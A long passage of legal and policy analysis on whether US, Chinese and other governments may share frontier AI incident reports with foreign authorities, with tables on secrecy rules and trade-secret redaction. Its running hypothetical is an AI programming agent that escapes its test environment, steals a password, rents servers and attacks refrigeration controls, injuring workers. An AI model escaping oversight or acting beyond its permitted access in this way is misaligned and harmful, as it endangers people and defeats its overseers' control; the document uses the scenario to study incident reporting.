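The Homeland Security Act directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to collaborate with international partners on "information related to cybersecurity risks and incidents". That should cover the escaped agent, so California's office would do better to send the report there than to an agency with no such mandate.

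In *Chrysler*, the government tried to infer a power to disclose from laws about other subjects. The Homeland Security Act provides much better authority because it explicitly covers work with foreign partners. But it does not mention confidential business information, and a developer could argue that collaboration means exchanging attack signatures and advice rather than company reports. The government could probably share the server addresses under the Act, but it might not be able to share the developer's internal account of its failed safeguards.

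This power also does not cover every AI incident. If a model gave someone expert help with a biological weapon and people were harmed, the incident would be reportable in California even if it involved no attack on a computer.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as the addresses of computers used in an attack. It protects companies that share them from lawsuits, exempts the information from FOIA, and limits how federal agencies may use it. The Act's definition of the non-federal bodies that can take part excludes any "foreign power", including the government of Canada. A developer that sends indicators directly to Ottawa therefore cannot rely on the Act's protection from lawsuits.

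The Act does not seem to forbid the government from sharing indicators abroad, and foreign partners have taken part in the cybersecurity agency's automated sharing system. That system generally removes the name of the company that supplied an indicator unless the company agrees to be named. An anonymous indicator may be all that Canada needs for a short alert, but it would not help Canadian engineers who wanted to question the developer.

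Congress let the 2015 Act lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest renewal keeps its protections in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, was insisting that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. If the Act lapses, information that companies have already shared stays protected and the cybersecurity agency can still work with foreign partners under the Homeland Security Act, but companies would have less reason to give the agency new information.

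The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident to the cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty starts only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026.

Under the 2022 Act, federal agencies may use reports only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity and preventing death or serious harm. The provision names federal bodies as recipients and does not mention foreign governments. The agency may share information from reports with infrastructure operators and the public after removing the victim's identity. It could therefore publish an anonymized warning that Canadians could read, but its power to send the full report to the Canadian government would have to come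 from another source, most likely its general mandate to work with foreign partners.

The 2022 Act might also bring in information that the AI laws would miss. If the company that owned the Fresno warehouse were large enough to be covered, it might have to report the attack as a victim, even if the developer had not yet noticed that its model was missing.

### What developers tell CAISI voluntarily

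CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests developers' models, may know more about a model than any office that collects incident reports. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on the models' capabilities and risks. CAISI could therefore have test results showing, for instance, that a model tends to look for ways out of its test environment.

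The agreements also show that developers will accept foreign involvement when they can choose the partner. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback, and the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies later that year. The confidentiality terms are largely unknown because the government does not appear to have published the agreements. The terms may let CAISI share information with Britain for testing but not with Canada after an accident.

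The Trade Secrets Act applies to what CAISI learns from developers, even though they provide it voluntarily. Another statute, which could be stricter, governs the cooperative research and development agreements that federal laboratories often make with companies. It forbids the government to disclose a partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. If CAISI's agreements with developers take this form, it would probably need a developer's permission before sharing anything sensitive with a foreign government.

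Moving the information to another department would not remove these limits. When one federal agency gives information to another, federal law generally holds the receiving officials to the same secrecy rules and penalties. If the State Department ran the American end of a channel with Beijing, as Karson and Koh suggest, a diplomat could not pass on a confidential CAISI finding just because it had arrived in a State Department memo.

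### Classification and export controls

A developer's report would not normally be classified when it reaches Washington. Officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. They could therefore classify an intelligence assessment of the incident, and perhaps parts of the developer's report if the government has gained control of the information in them.

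Classification makes sharing harder with most countries, but the government already has procedures and secure networks for giving classified information to its closest allies, including Canada. An intelligence agency might be able to send Canada a secret assessment more easily than the Commerce Department could send an unclassified company report. The executive order on classified information also lets an agency head disclose it to people without clearance when there is an imminent threat to life. Those people could include the officials responsible for evacuating the Vancouver warehouse. This exception does not override the Trade Secrets Act, so the agency would still need legal authority to disclose the developer's confidential information.

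China has no comparable arrangements with the United States. If officials classified the details of an incident, they would probably have to prepare an unclassified version before using the channel with Beijing.

Export controls are a separate barrier, because sending certain technical information abroad counts as an export. A four-item state report is unlikely to contain anything controlled, but logs, source code or instructions for making a weapon might be. The rules are generally much tighter for China than for Canada. A separate secrecy law covers information about designing nuclear weapons, and it can apply even if a private company or its model produced the information.

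The Commerce Department's controls on technology for hacking tools exclude information exchanged for "cyber incident response" with those responsible for fixing the problem. Engineers could probably explain to responders in Vancouver how the agent was spreading without a license under those controls. The exclusion would not cover the model's weights, but the responders would not need them to shut down a server.

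### Two bills that would move reporting to Washington

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) have worked on two proposals that would create a federal reporting duty. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June, and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a narrower bill that followed in July. Neither contains a power to share incident reports.

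| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Who may see them | Personnel with a specific need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | The same |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with "like-minded" governments, mainly on standards and research | No provision |
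| State laws | Overrides laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Overrides new duties on incident reporting and some other subjects |
| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |

Both proposals would give the federal government more information to share. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The June draft also includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which, read literally, could cover every successful attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

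The form in the FRONTIER Act starts with almost the same items as California's, but the Under Secretary could add others by regulation, such as the countries affected and whether the danger has passed. A foreign government would want to know those two facts first.

The rules on access would make it harder to pass that information on. Both proposals require officials to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. This requirement clearly applies to incident reports, unlike a similar phrase in California's law, which probably applies only to risk summaries about internal models. "Personnel" most naturally means people who work for the department, which would exclude a Canadian regulator, even one with an excellent reason to see a report. The proposals make an express exception for state attorneys general, which suggests that their drafters did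 not expect other outsiders to have access.

Under *Chrysler*, a regulation probably could not solve this problem. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary make rules on report formats, redactions and secure transmission to state attorneys general. A court would struggle to find in that list any sign that Congress meant reports to go abroad, especially given the need-to-know rule. The department could still rely on the arguments about presidential power and developer consent, but its position would be weaker than the cybersecurity agency's is today.

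The FRONTIER Act does little to protect incident reports from FOIA requests. It expressly exempts the assessments that independent reviewers prepare for the largest developers, but has no similar provision for incident reports. The department would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another general exemption, which might not cover facts with no commercial value. A journalist might therefore be able to obtain part of a report that the department thought it could not send to Canada.

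Some information would become public by another route. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, which foreign governments could then read. But the Secretary would not have to publish the first, provisional order, which could last up to 45 days, and a warning would be most useful during that period.

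The June draft has more on foreign cooperation, though little of it concerns incidents. CAISI would share best practices with allies, coordinate on testing with partner institutions and help represent the United States in international forums. Other agencies would seek coalitions with like-minded governments on standards, research and protecting technology. China could not join these coalitions unless the US Trade Representative found that it had kept the promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. That restriction would make the section a poor legal basis for sharing confidential reports with China. It would not by itself prohibit the incident channel with Beijing, because a line for urgent warnings is not one of the coalitions the section describes.

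The draft also protects information that companies give CAISI in the course of its general work. CAISI could not make it public without consent, and no "Federal, State, local, or Tribal government" could use it to regulate the company's activities. That list omits foreign governments, so if CAISI lawfully shared a test result with a Canadian regulator, the draft would not stop the regulator from using it against the developer. Developers would probably want a confidentiality arrangement to prevent that.

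The draft would renew the 2015 cyber law until 2035 and would also let agencies use shared information to rapidly alert other federal bodies to a threat. It would not add foreign governments to the bodies that can take part.

Both proposals would also reduce the role of the states. The FRONTIER Act would prevent a state from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including incident reporting. A state could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, because they were already in force. But the word "enforce" suggests that the Act would cover existing laws too, and developers would certainly argue that it does. The June draft's effect on SB 53 is less clear, because the draft would override laws on developing models but preserve those on activities after deployment, and SB 53 covers both.

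If the FRONTIER Act ended state reporting, a foreign government could no longer get a report from New York or a telephone warning from California based on a report. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive copies of the federal reports, but the bill does not authorize them to send those copies abroad.

Congress does not seem close to passing either proposal. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to two House committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

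### When a developer files federally instead

Federal secrecy rules could replace state ones even without a new law overriding the state rules, because a developer may choose to follow a federal reporting rule that the state has designated as equivalent to its own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that chooses to follow the federal requirements and fails to meet them also violates California law.

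California does not appear to have designated anything yet. The 2022 cyber law would be an awkward choice, because a model can cause a critical safety incident without a cyberattack. California can also designate guidance documents, so it could in principle accept a reporting scheme that CAISI set up without an act of Congress.

When a developer files a report directly with a federal agency, the state's recipient list does not apply. FOIA governs public requests for the report, and the Trade Secrets Act governs disclosure by officials. An agency with only a general mandate, like CAISI's, might be less free to warn Canada than the cybersecurity agency would have been if California had sent it the same report.

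If California received no copy, its officials would not know enough to call Vancouver. New York would get its copy from the developer, not from a federal official, so the Trade Secrets Act would not restrict what New York did with it. New York could still share the report with "other governmental entities" at its own discretion, even if the federal agency decided it had no authority to send the same document abroad.

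## Do China and other countries let incident reports leave?

The incident channel between the United States and China will be hard to sustain if only one of them can lawfully use it. Chinese law strictly limits what companies may send to foreign authorities, but it restricts the government much less. The Chinese government could probably send the US government a short warning about a Chinese model, unless officials had classified the facts as a state secret. Even then, the law provides a procedure for sharing them.

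Suppose the escaped programming agent came from a laboratory in Hangzhou instead of San Francisco and injured the same workers in Fresno and Vancouver.

### What may a Chinese developer send abroad?

The main restriction is Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Organizations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Chinese authorities handle requests from such bodies themselves, under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity.

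Earlier drafts of the law covered only data that a foreign body had requested. The final version dropped that condition, so a company cannot avoid the rule by volunteering the data, according to the law firm Global Law Office (2021). The fine can reach 5 million yuan, or about $700,000 (Clifford Chance, *PRC Data Security Law*, 2021). The law does not identify the authority that gives approval (Gibson Dunn, 2021), which would be a serious problem for a company trying to send a warning overnight.

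The Vancouver police are a law enforcement body. The EU's AI Office probably is too, because the Chinese term also covers regulators that enforce administrative rules. If the Hangzhou developer sold its model in Europe, it could have to report to the AI Office within days and need the Chinese government's permission to include logs showing how the escape happened. It could send logs stored in Germany without that permission, because Article 36 covers only data stored in China. The article probably wouldn't cover reports to a foreign safety institute that tests models but has no enforcement role, although other Chinese rules on data exports might apply.

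The law defines "data" as any record of information. The developer could argue that this does not cover a spoken warning, but an engineer who read from a log over the phone would risk breaking the law.

China also restricts information about software flaws. Under rules issued in 2021, companies must report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. If the agent had spread through a flaw in Canadian refrigeration software, the developer could tell the Canadian manufacturer, but not the Canadian government, about the flaw.

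None of this prevents the Chinese government from sending its own notice. Article 36 requires companies and individuals to get approval from the state, which the state can grant. A foreign ministry such as the US State Department is also not a law enforcement body in the ordinary sense. The article does not expressly authorize unsolicited warnings, but the government conducts foreign relations under its general powers. The State Council's Network Data Security Regulations, in force since January 2025, commit the state to promoting international exchange and cooperation, but they are too general to establish what an official may share.

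### Would Beijing know about the incident?

China does not appear to have a law specifically requiring frontier AI developers to report dangerous incidents. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that promises stronger risk monitoring. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, describes the article as a statement of principle that places no direct duty on most companies. China intends to speed up AI legislation, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026).

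For now, general rules on cybersecurity incidents fill part of the gap. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them in September 2025, and they took effect that November. They apply to anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which would include an AI laboratory. An ordinary company must report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours of detecting it, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report.

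The report must contain far more than California's four items. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* lists, among other things, the systems affected, the harm, the likely cause, the attack route, the vulnerabilities exploited and any request for help. A company that cannot establish the cause in time may send the basic facts first. It then has 24 hours to supply the rest according to CBL Translations, or 72 according to JETRO. The company must also send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. If Beijing chose to share such a report, Canadian engineers could learn a great deal from it.

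But the Hangzhou incident might not be reportable. The thresholds that Zhong Lun considers most relevant to ordinary companies are direct losses above 5 million yuan, a leak of more than a million people's personal information, a leak of important data that threatens national security, and the disruption of essential services for more than 100,000 people or 30% of a prefecture. Injuries to eleven workers would not meet any of these. The rules also define an incident partly by its harm to "the country, society, and economy", which most naturally means China's. If all the damage was in Fresno and Vancouver, the Chinese government might first learn of the incident from Canada.

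China's national government might not hear quickly about smaller domestic incidents either. According to JETRO, provincial offices must pass reports to the national office within an hour only for the two most serious levels of incident, which start at 20 million yuan for financial damage. A report of an incident that caused 6 million yuan in damage could stay with officials in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou.

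China's reporting rules have no confidentiality clause or recipient list, and they do not mention foreign governments. Article 38 of the Data Security Law separately requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that they learn in their work, and bars them from leaking it or providing it to others "unlawfully". As with the US Trade Secrets Act, this protection depends largely on what counts as lawful. A Chinese developer would probably have much less chance than an American one of persuading a court to stop a transfer that the central government wanted.

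### When the facts are a state secret

China's State Secrets Law, whose latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024, is the law that could most easily stop a Chinese warning from reaching other countries. Ross notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the revision kept the original definition of state secrets, which covers a broad range of topics. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires officials to classify matters in fields such as science and technology, economic development, foreign affairs, national security and criminal investigations if a leak could harm national security or interests. A report on how a leading Chinese model escaped could fall into several of these fields.

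An incident report in one of these fields becomes a state secret only if an official classifies it. If the official is unsure because the published categories do not cover the matter, the State Council's implementing regulations require the official to classify it provisionally, protect it and refer the question to the secrecy authorities within ten working days. The authorities then have another ten working days to decide. A warning about a spreading model could therefore wait four weeks for an answer, unless senior officials intervened. The law provides for discipline if an official wrongly classifies something, or fails to classify it, with serious consequences, but an official who had to decide quickly would probably find it safer to classify.

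Classification would also restrict a short warning. In California, an official may be able to avoid the limits on sending a report by writing a two-sentence warning instead. But under the Chinese regulations, a summary of a classified matter takes on its classification. Officials can reduce this problem by marking only some points in a document as secret. The Cyberspace Administration could then classify the explanation of the escape but not the fact that a runaway program was attacking refrigeration systems.

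Chinese officials could still give the US government a classified detail if it needed one. Article 37 of the State Secrets Law lets state bodies and other organizations that handle secrets give them to foreign recipients under separate state rules. The implementing regulations, in force since September 2024, require the organization providing the secrets to review and assess the transfer, sign a confidentiality agreement and make sure the recipient follows the secrecy requirements.

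This sharing power is wider than the EU's in one respect, because the recipient does not have to be a regulator. A foreign ministry or an international organization could qualify. An emergency channel would need a standing agreement, but the regulations don't specify whether one agreement with the United States would cover every later incident or whether each transfer would need its own. They also set no deadline for the review.

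It would also need a secure line. The State Secrets Law prohibits sending secrets over the internet, by telephone or by radio without protective measures that meet state standards. An ordinary telephone could carry an unclassified alert but not the classified details. Anyone who skipped these steps could face a much longer prison sentence than an American official. China's Criminal Law normally punishes unlawfully giving state secrets or intelligence to foreign organizations with five to ten years in prison, while the maximum under the US Trade Secrets Act is one year.

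A Chinese agency can also publish information that it classified in the course of its own work, and official publication declassifies it. China could therefore warn the whole world without a confidentiality agreement, but it would normally need one to give the same classified facts to the United States alone.

Some reports would fall into a lower category called "work secrets", which covers matters that an agency produces or obtains in its work and that are not state secrets, but whose disclosure would do some harm. A developer's incident report could easily fit. Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the work secrets rule applies mainly to government staff and not to foreign companies. That makes it the closest Chinese equivalent to professional secrecy in the EU. The State Secrets Law leaves the details to other rules, and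 neither it nor the implementing regulations set conditions for giving work secrets to a foreign government. Central government bodies define the work secrets in their own fields, so the Cyberspace Administration could presumably allow for incident warnings when it defines its own.

The State Secrets Law could also help foreign governments that want to warn China. It covers secrets that China has promised a foreign party to keep. If Beijing promised to protect an American warning, officials could classify the warning and punish anyone who leaked it. This would provide some of the protection that the EU requires before it shares a confidential report. However, other Chinese agencies could still use the information if officials decided that those agencies needed it for their work.

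### Who in Beijing would send the warning?

The law leaves Chinese officials considerable discretion, but it is unclear who would exercise it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight ministries and other state bodies with a stake in AI, as well as a newer network of technical experts, and finds that none is clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The people with authority are often not the ones who understand the models, and the Asia Society finds a similar gap in Washington.

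In the Hangzhou case, the Cyberspace Administration might hold the report, the Ministry of State Security might want to classify it, and the foreign ministry might have the channel to Washington. They could agree on a warning within an hour if a senior leader told them to. Otherwise, each would have a reason to wait for the others.

### Vietnam, South Korea and the United Kingdom

**Vietnam** has the most direct AI reporting duty of these three countries. Under its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or withdrawing the system and notifying the authorities through a national AI portal. The definition of a serious incident includes events that cause or threaten significant harm, so it should cover some near misses that the EU and American state laws leave out.

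The law does not appear to specifically authorize sending these reports abroad. If a report contains state secrets, Vietnam's secrecy legislation applies. Under the 2018 version, which legislators have since revised, senior officials could give secrets to foreign bodies taking part in a cooperation program or in official work connected with the secrets. The recipient had to ask in writing and promise to protect the secrets. That procedure suits planned cooperation better than an emergency, because a foreign government cannot ask for details of an incident it does not know about. If a report is unclassified, the government could probably send a warning through ordinary diplomatic channels.

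**South Korea** regulates frontier models but does not seem to require a separate report for each AI incident. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, about the same threshold as the American state laws. Developers must set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of their risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

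Korean cyber law fills part of the gap. Providers of online services must report a breach to the ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency within 24 hours of learning of it. In a major breach, the ministry can form an investigation team. The team may use the material the company hands over only to find the cause and prepare countermeasures, and must destroy it afterwards. The same law requires the government to cooperate with other countries and international organizations in preventing attacks on networks. Warning Canada about a spreading agent would fit both rules, since Canadian help could be part of the countermeasures. Sending the company's whole file would be harder to justify, and officials who disclose official secrets can face prosecution.

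**The United Kingdom** has no statutory duty to report AI incidents. Its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers, so what it may tell a foreign government depends largely on those arrangements and the general law of confidence.

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services and some digital services, such as cloud providers, to report significant incidents within 72 hours. A frontier developer would be covered only if it also ran one of those services. The regulations allow authorities to share information with public authorities in the EU when this is necessary and proportionate, but don't require them to include confidential information. They don't name Canada as a recipient, so, as in California, it is unclear whether naming some recipients excludes the rest. The British government has a stronger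 case for sharing than California does, because it conducts foreign relations under powers that don't depend on a statute. It could use those powers to send a short warning, though a court might not let it use them to get around limits that Parliament had set. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced by the government in November 2025, contains new rules on both reporting and sharing.

### Where each country places the restriction

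American law mainly restricts the officials who receive a report, while Chinese law restricts companies more than the government. For an agreement between the two countries to work, American officials would therefore need clearer authority to share reports, and China would need to decide who sends a warning and how to keep classification from delaying it.

| Jurisdiction | Receiving body | Main secrecy rule | Foreign recipients permitted | Conditions |
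|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office or national market surveillance authorities | Professional secrecy under Article 78 | Regulatory authorities of third countries | Necessity, compliance with international and trade agreements, and a confidentiality arrangement; no arrangement announced for AI incidents |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Public-records exemption and recipient list | None named | Full report probably barred; short alert probably allowed |
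| Illinois | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | Public-records exemption and recipient list | None named | Full report probably barred; short alert probably allowed |
| New York | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Public-records exemption | "Other governmental entities", which may include foreign ones | At the office's discretion |
| United States, federal | Any federal agency to which a state sends the report | Trade Secrets Act | None named for AI reports; international partners for cyber incidents | Legal authority or the developer's consent |
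| China | Cyberspace offices and, in some cases, the police (cyber incidents) | State Secrets Law, work secrets and Article 38 of the Data Security Law | Foreign recipients generally | For state secrets, a review and a confidentiality agreement; otherwise largely at the government's discretion |
| Vietnam | Authorities responsible for AI, through a national portal | State secrets legislation | Foreign bodies in cooperation programs or related official work | For state secrets, a written request and a promise of protection under the 2018 law |
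| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT or Korea Internet & Security Agency (cyber incidents) | Limits on using investigation material; official secrets | Other countries and international organizations, under a general duty to cooperate | Purpose must be to prevent attacks on networks |
| United Kingdom | Sector regulators (cyber incidents) | Limits on sharing in the 2018 regulations; law of confidence | EU public authorities named; others possible under general foreign-relations powers | Necessity and proportionality under the 2018 regulations |

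## Can a trade-secret claim stop a notification?

A developer that doesn't want its incident report shared with a foreign government will probably argue that the report contains trade secrets. This is a weak argument against sharing a short warning, because the facts that people abroad need have little commercial value. It is a much stronger argument against sharing a root cause analysis or test results. A government that promised secrecy when it received a report may also have to pay compensation if it breaks that promise.

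### What makes information a trade secret

Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, sets a test that the United States, China, Canada and the European Union have all accepted. Information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
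- whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, has the same three conditions. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the directive follows the precise wording of TRIPS.

The American definition in the U.S. Code is longer and lists examples, including designs, prototypes, methods and computer code. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction, reduces it to practically the same three conditions. Since 2016, the information has had to be unknown to people who could profit from it, rather than to "the public". If every frontier AI laboratory already uses a safeguard, the public's ignorance of it doesn't make it a trade secret.

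A description of how a developer trains its agents could easily meet all three conditions. The bare fact that its agent injured eleven people would be harder to protect as a trade secret. The developer could argue that the news would hurt its finances, which the directive's preamble treats as a sign of commercial value. But the preamble also requires a legitimate interest in secrecy, and a court would probably not accept that a company has a legitimate interest in hiding an accident from the people at risk.

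The company also has to say what the secret is. California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it, telling the court that details of its datasets were "highly valuable — and kept secret" (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by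 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

By the same reasoning, a developer would have to point to particular sentences in an incident report and explain what a rival would gain from them. Marking the first page "trade secret" would not protect the whole report.

In Europe, too, a company's trade-secret claim is not final. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 case about a credit-scoring firm that would not explain an automated decision, the EU's Court of Justice held that a supervisory authority or court must decide what secrecy protects. According to Gauci, the decision-maker must weigh the competing interests in each case. The dispute arose under data protection law, so the Court might apply different rules to an incident report, but it is unlikely to let AI developers judge their own claims.

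### Does telling a government destroy the secret?

A trade-secret claim normally does not stop a notification if the officials who receive it have a duty to keep the information confidential. Information can remain a trade secret when several people know it, as long as it isn't common knowledge in the industry. A developer that describes its test environment to the AI Office therefore keeps its trade secret, because EU officials must protect the information they receive.

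Sharing a report puts a trade secret at risk when the recipients have no duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right. That rule concerns disclosure by the owner. If California sent a report to Canada over the developer's objection, a court might be more lenient, because the developer had done what it could to protect the secret and a disclosure to one Canadian engineer would not make it known throughout the industry. But a developer would not want to rely on that. A confidentiality arrangement, which Article 78 of the AI Act requires before the EU shares a confidential report, therefore also protects the developer's legal claim to its secret.

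Trade-secret law does little to stop an authority from sharing reports. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" by federal, state and local government bodies from the federal trade-secret chapter. The EU directive leaves in place rules that allow authorities to disclose information they hold, and treats disclosure that the law allows as lawful. TRIPS requires countries to let companies prevent disclosures "contrary to honest commercial practices", such as a breach of contract or of confidence. A government that warns another government about a runaway model is not engaged in commerce, but if it had promised the developer secrecy, the developer might call the warning a breach of confidence.

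A trade-secret claim therefore depends mostly on other rules to stop a notification. Article 78, the state recipient lists and the criminal bar on federal officials determine whether sharing is lawful. Some of these rules also protect confidential business information that is not a trade secret, so they may bar an official from sending a fact to Canada even if it fails the three-part test.

An employee who tips off the Canadian government could not safely rely on federal trade-secret law either. Subject to further conditions, the U.S. Code protects people from liability when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a "Federal, State, or local government official", but it does not list foreign officials.

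### Which facts does Canada need?

In the hypothetical incident, the full file on the escaped programming agent would contain information valuable to a rival, along with facts that everyone should know.

| Fact | Plausibly a trade secret? | Does Canada need it to protect people? | Can officials leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time | No | Yes, to search server records | No |
| Type of harm | No | Yes | No |
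| Model name | Perhaps, if the model is unreleased | Rarely | Yes; "an AI programming agent" would do |
| Affected systems | Mostly not | Yes, urgently | No |
| Failure that caused the incident | Yes, where it reveals how the developer builds or controls its models | Only the part that explains how the agent spreads | Yes, except for that part |
| Evaluation results | Yes, if detailed | Only the conclusion about what else the agent can attack | Yes, if a sentence states the conclusion |
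| Security weaknesses | Often | Yes for flaws in Canadian equipment; usually not for flaws in the developer's network | In part; safety instructions can sometimes replace the details |
| Model architecture and weights | Yes, unless the developer has published them | No | Yes |

The first, second and fourth rows are enough for a useful alert. Canadian officials could tell warehouses to disconnect their refrigeration controls and ask cloud companies to look for the rented servers. The servers' addresses would help a rival very little. Some details of the warehouses' equipment might be confidential, but they would belong to the warehouse owners, not the AI developer.

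The name of a model the public already uses is not a secret, but naming an unreleased model might reveal that a new product exists, which could be valuable to a competitor for a few months. Omitting the name protects the developer only partly, because a reader might still guess it. The omission also makes follow-up harder, although Canadian engineers could send their questions through an American official who knows which company to call.

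The cause of the incident is the most difficult item to edit. Suppose that the agent found a flaw in the developer's test environment, stole a password and used it to rent servers. Describing the flaw could reveal how the developer trains its agents, and Canada does not need that description to stop the attack. Canada does need to know that the agent rents servers with stolen passwords, so that investigators know where to look. Deleting the whole paragraph on causes would therefore remove the most useful sentence in the report along with the most sensitive one. The editing requires someone with technical knowledge, whom an emergency office may not have on duty at night.

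Evaluation results also need careful editing. Detailed scores, including those for methods that failed, could save a rival from repeating the same experiments. Canada would mainly want to know whether the agent could attack other industrial equipment, such as water pumps. A statement that the agent has done so in tests would answer that question without revealing how the tests work. But Canadian engineers might need the details if they had to find their own defense.

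The file describes security weaknesses in different companies' systems. If the refrigeration software has an unpatched flaw, Canadian warehouses need protection from it, and any secret belongs to the software maker. Telling the warehouses to disconnect the controls may be enough for a day or two, but the food will eventually warm up, so somebody has to fix the software. Canada does not need details of the weakness in the developer's own network unless the agent is using the same method against Canadian companies.

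Canada would not need the model's architecture or weights in an emergency. If cloud companies needed help finding copies of the model, the developer could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weight file. A company could check files on its servers against the code but could not reconstruct the weights from it. This method would miss any copies the agent had altered, even slightly.

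A combination of facts can also be a trade secret, even if each fact is public, because TRIPS and the EU directive protect information "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A rival might work out how far ahead a developer was from a notice that gave the date, the internal use of the model and the model's ability to take over industrial controls. This risk seems a weak reason to withhold a warning while people are in danger, but a better reason to delay a detailed account of an incident that is over.

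### Why developers want caution

Developers have good reasons to worry about what a foreign government would do with the rest of the file. That government might own or favor a competitor. This is an obvious concern with China, which has its own leading laboratories, but friendly governments also support particular developers. In 2024 the Canadian government committed up to C$240 million to help the Toronto developer Cohere get access to computing power. A Canadian official who learned how an American rival tests its agents might be tempted to pass the information to a competitor.

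The foreign country's disclosure law may also differ. Canada's Access to Information Act generally requires federal institutions to withhold other companies' trade secrets and anything that a foreign government supplied in confidence, so the difference may be small there. It could be much larger in a country without such rules, or where the security services can read any file.

Hackers can steal a report even from an honest recipient. In 2023, hackers based in China broke into email accounts at the US State and Commerce Departments, including the Commerce Secretary's. A report may not be safe at home either, but each extra copy gives hackers another place to look.

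The last worry, that technical detail could help someone repeat the attack, is about security more than competition. The danger is greatest in the first days, before anyone has fixed the flaw, which is also when a foreign government would most want the information.

American industry groups have made a broader version of this argument against federal legislation. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, said that auditing and data-sharing requirements in the draft Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The risk is real because audits can examine a company's systems in detail, but a two-sentence alert about an ammonia leak reveals much less than an audit.

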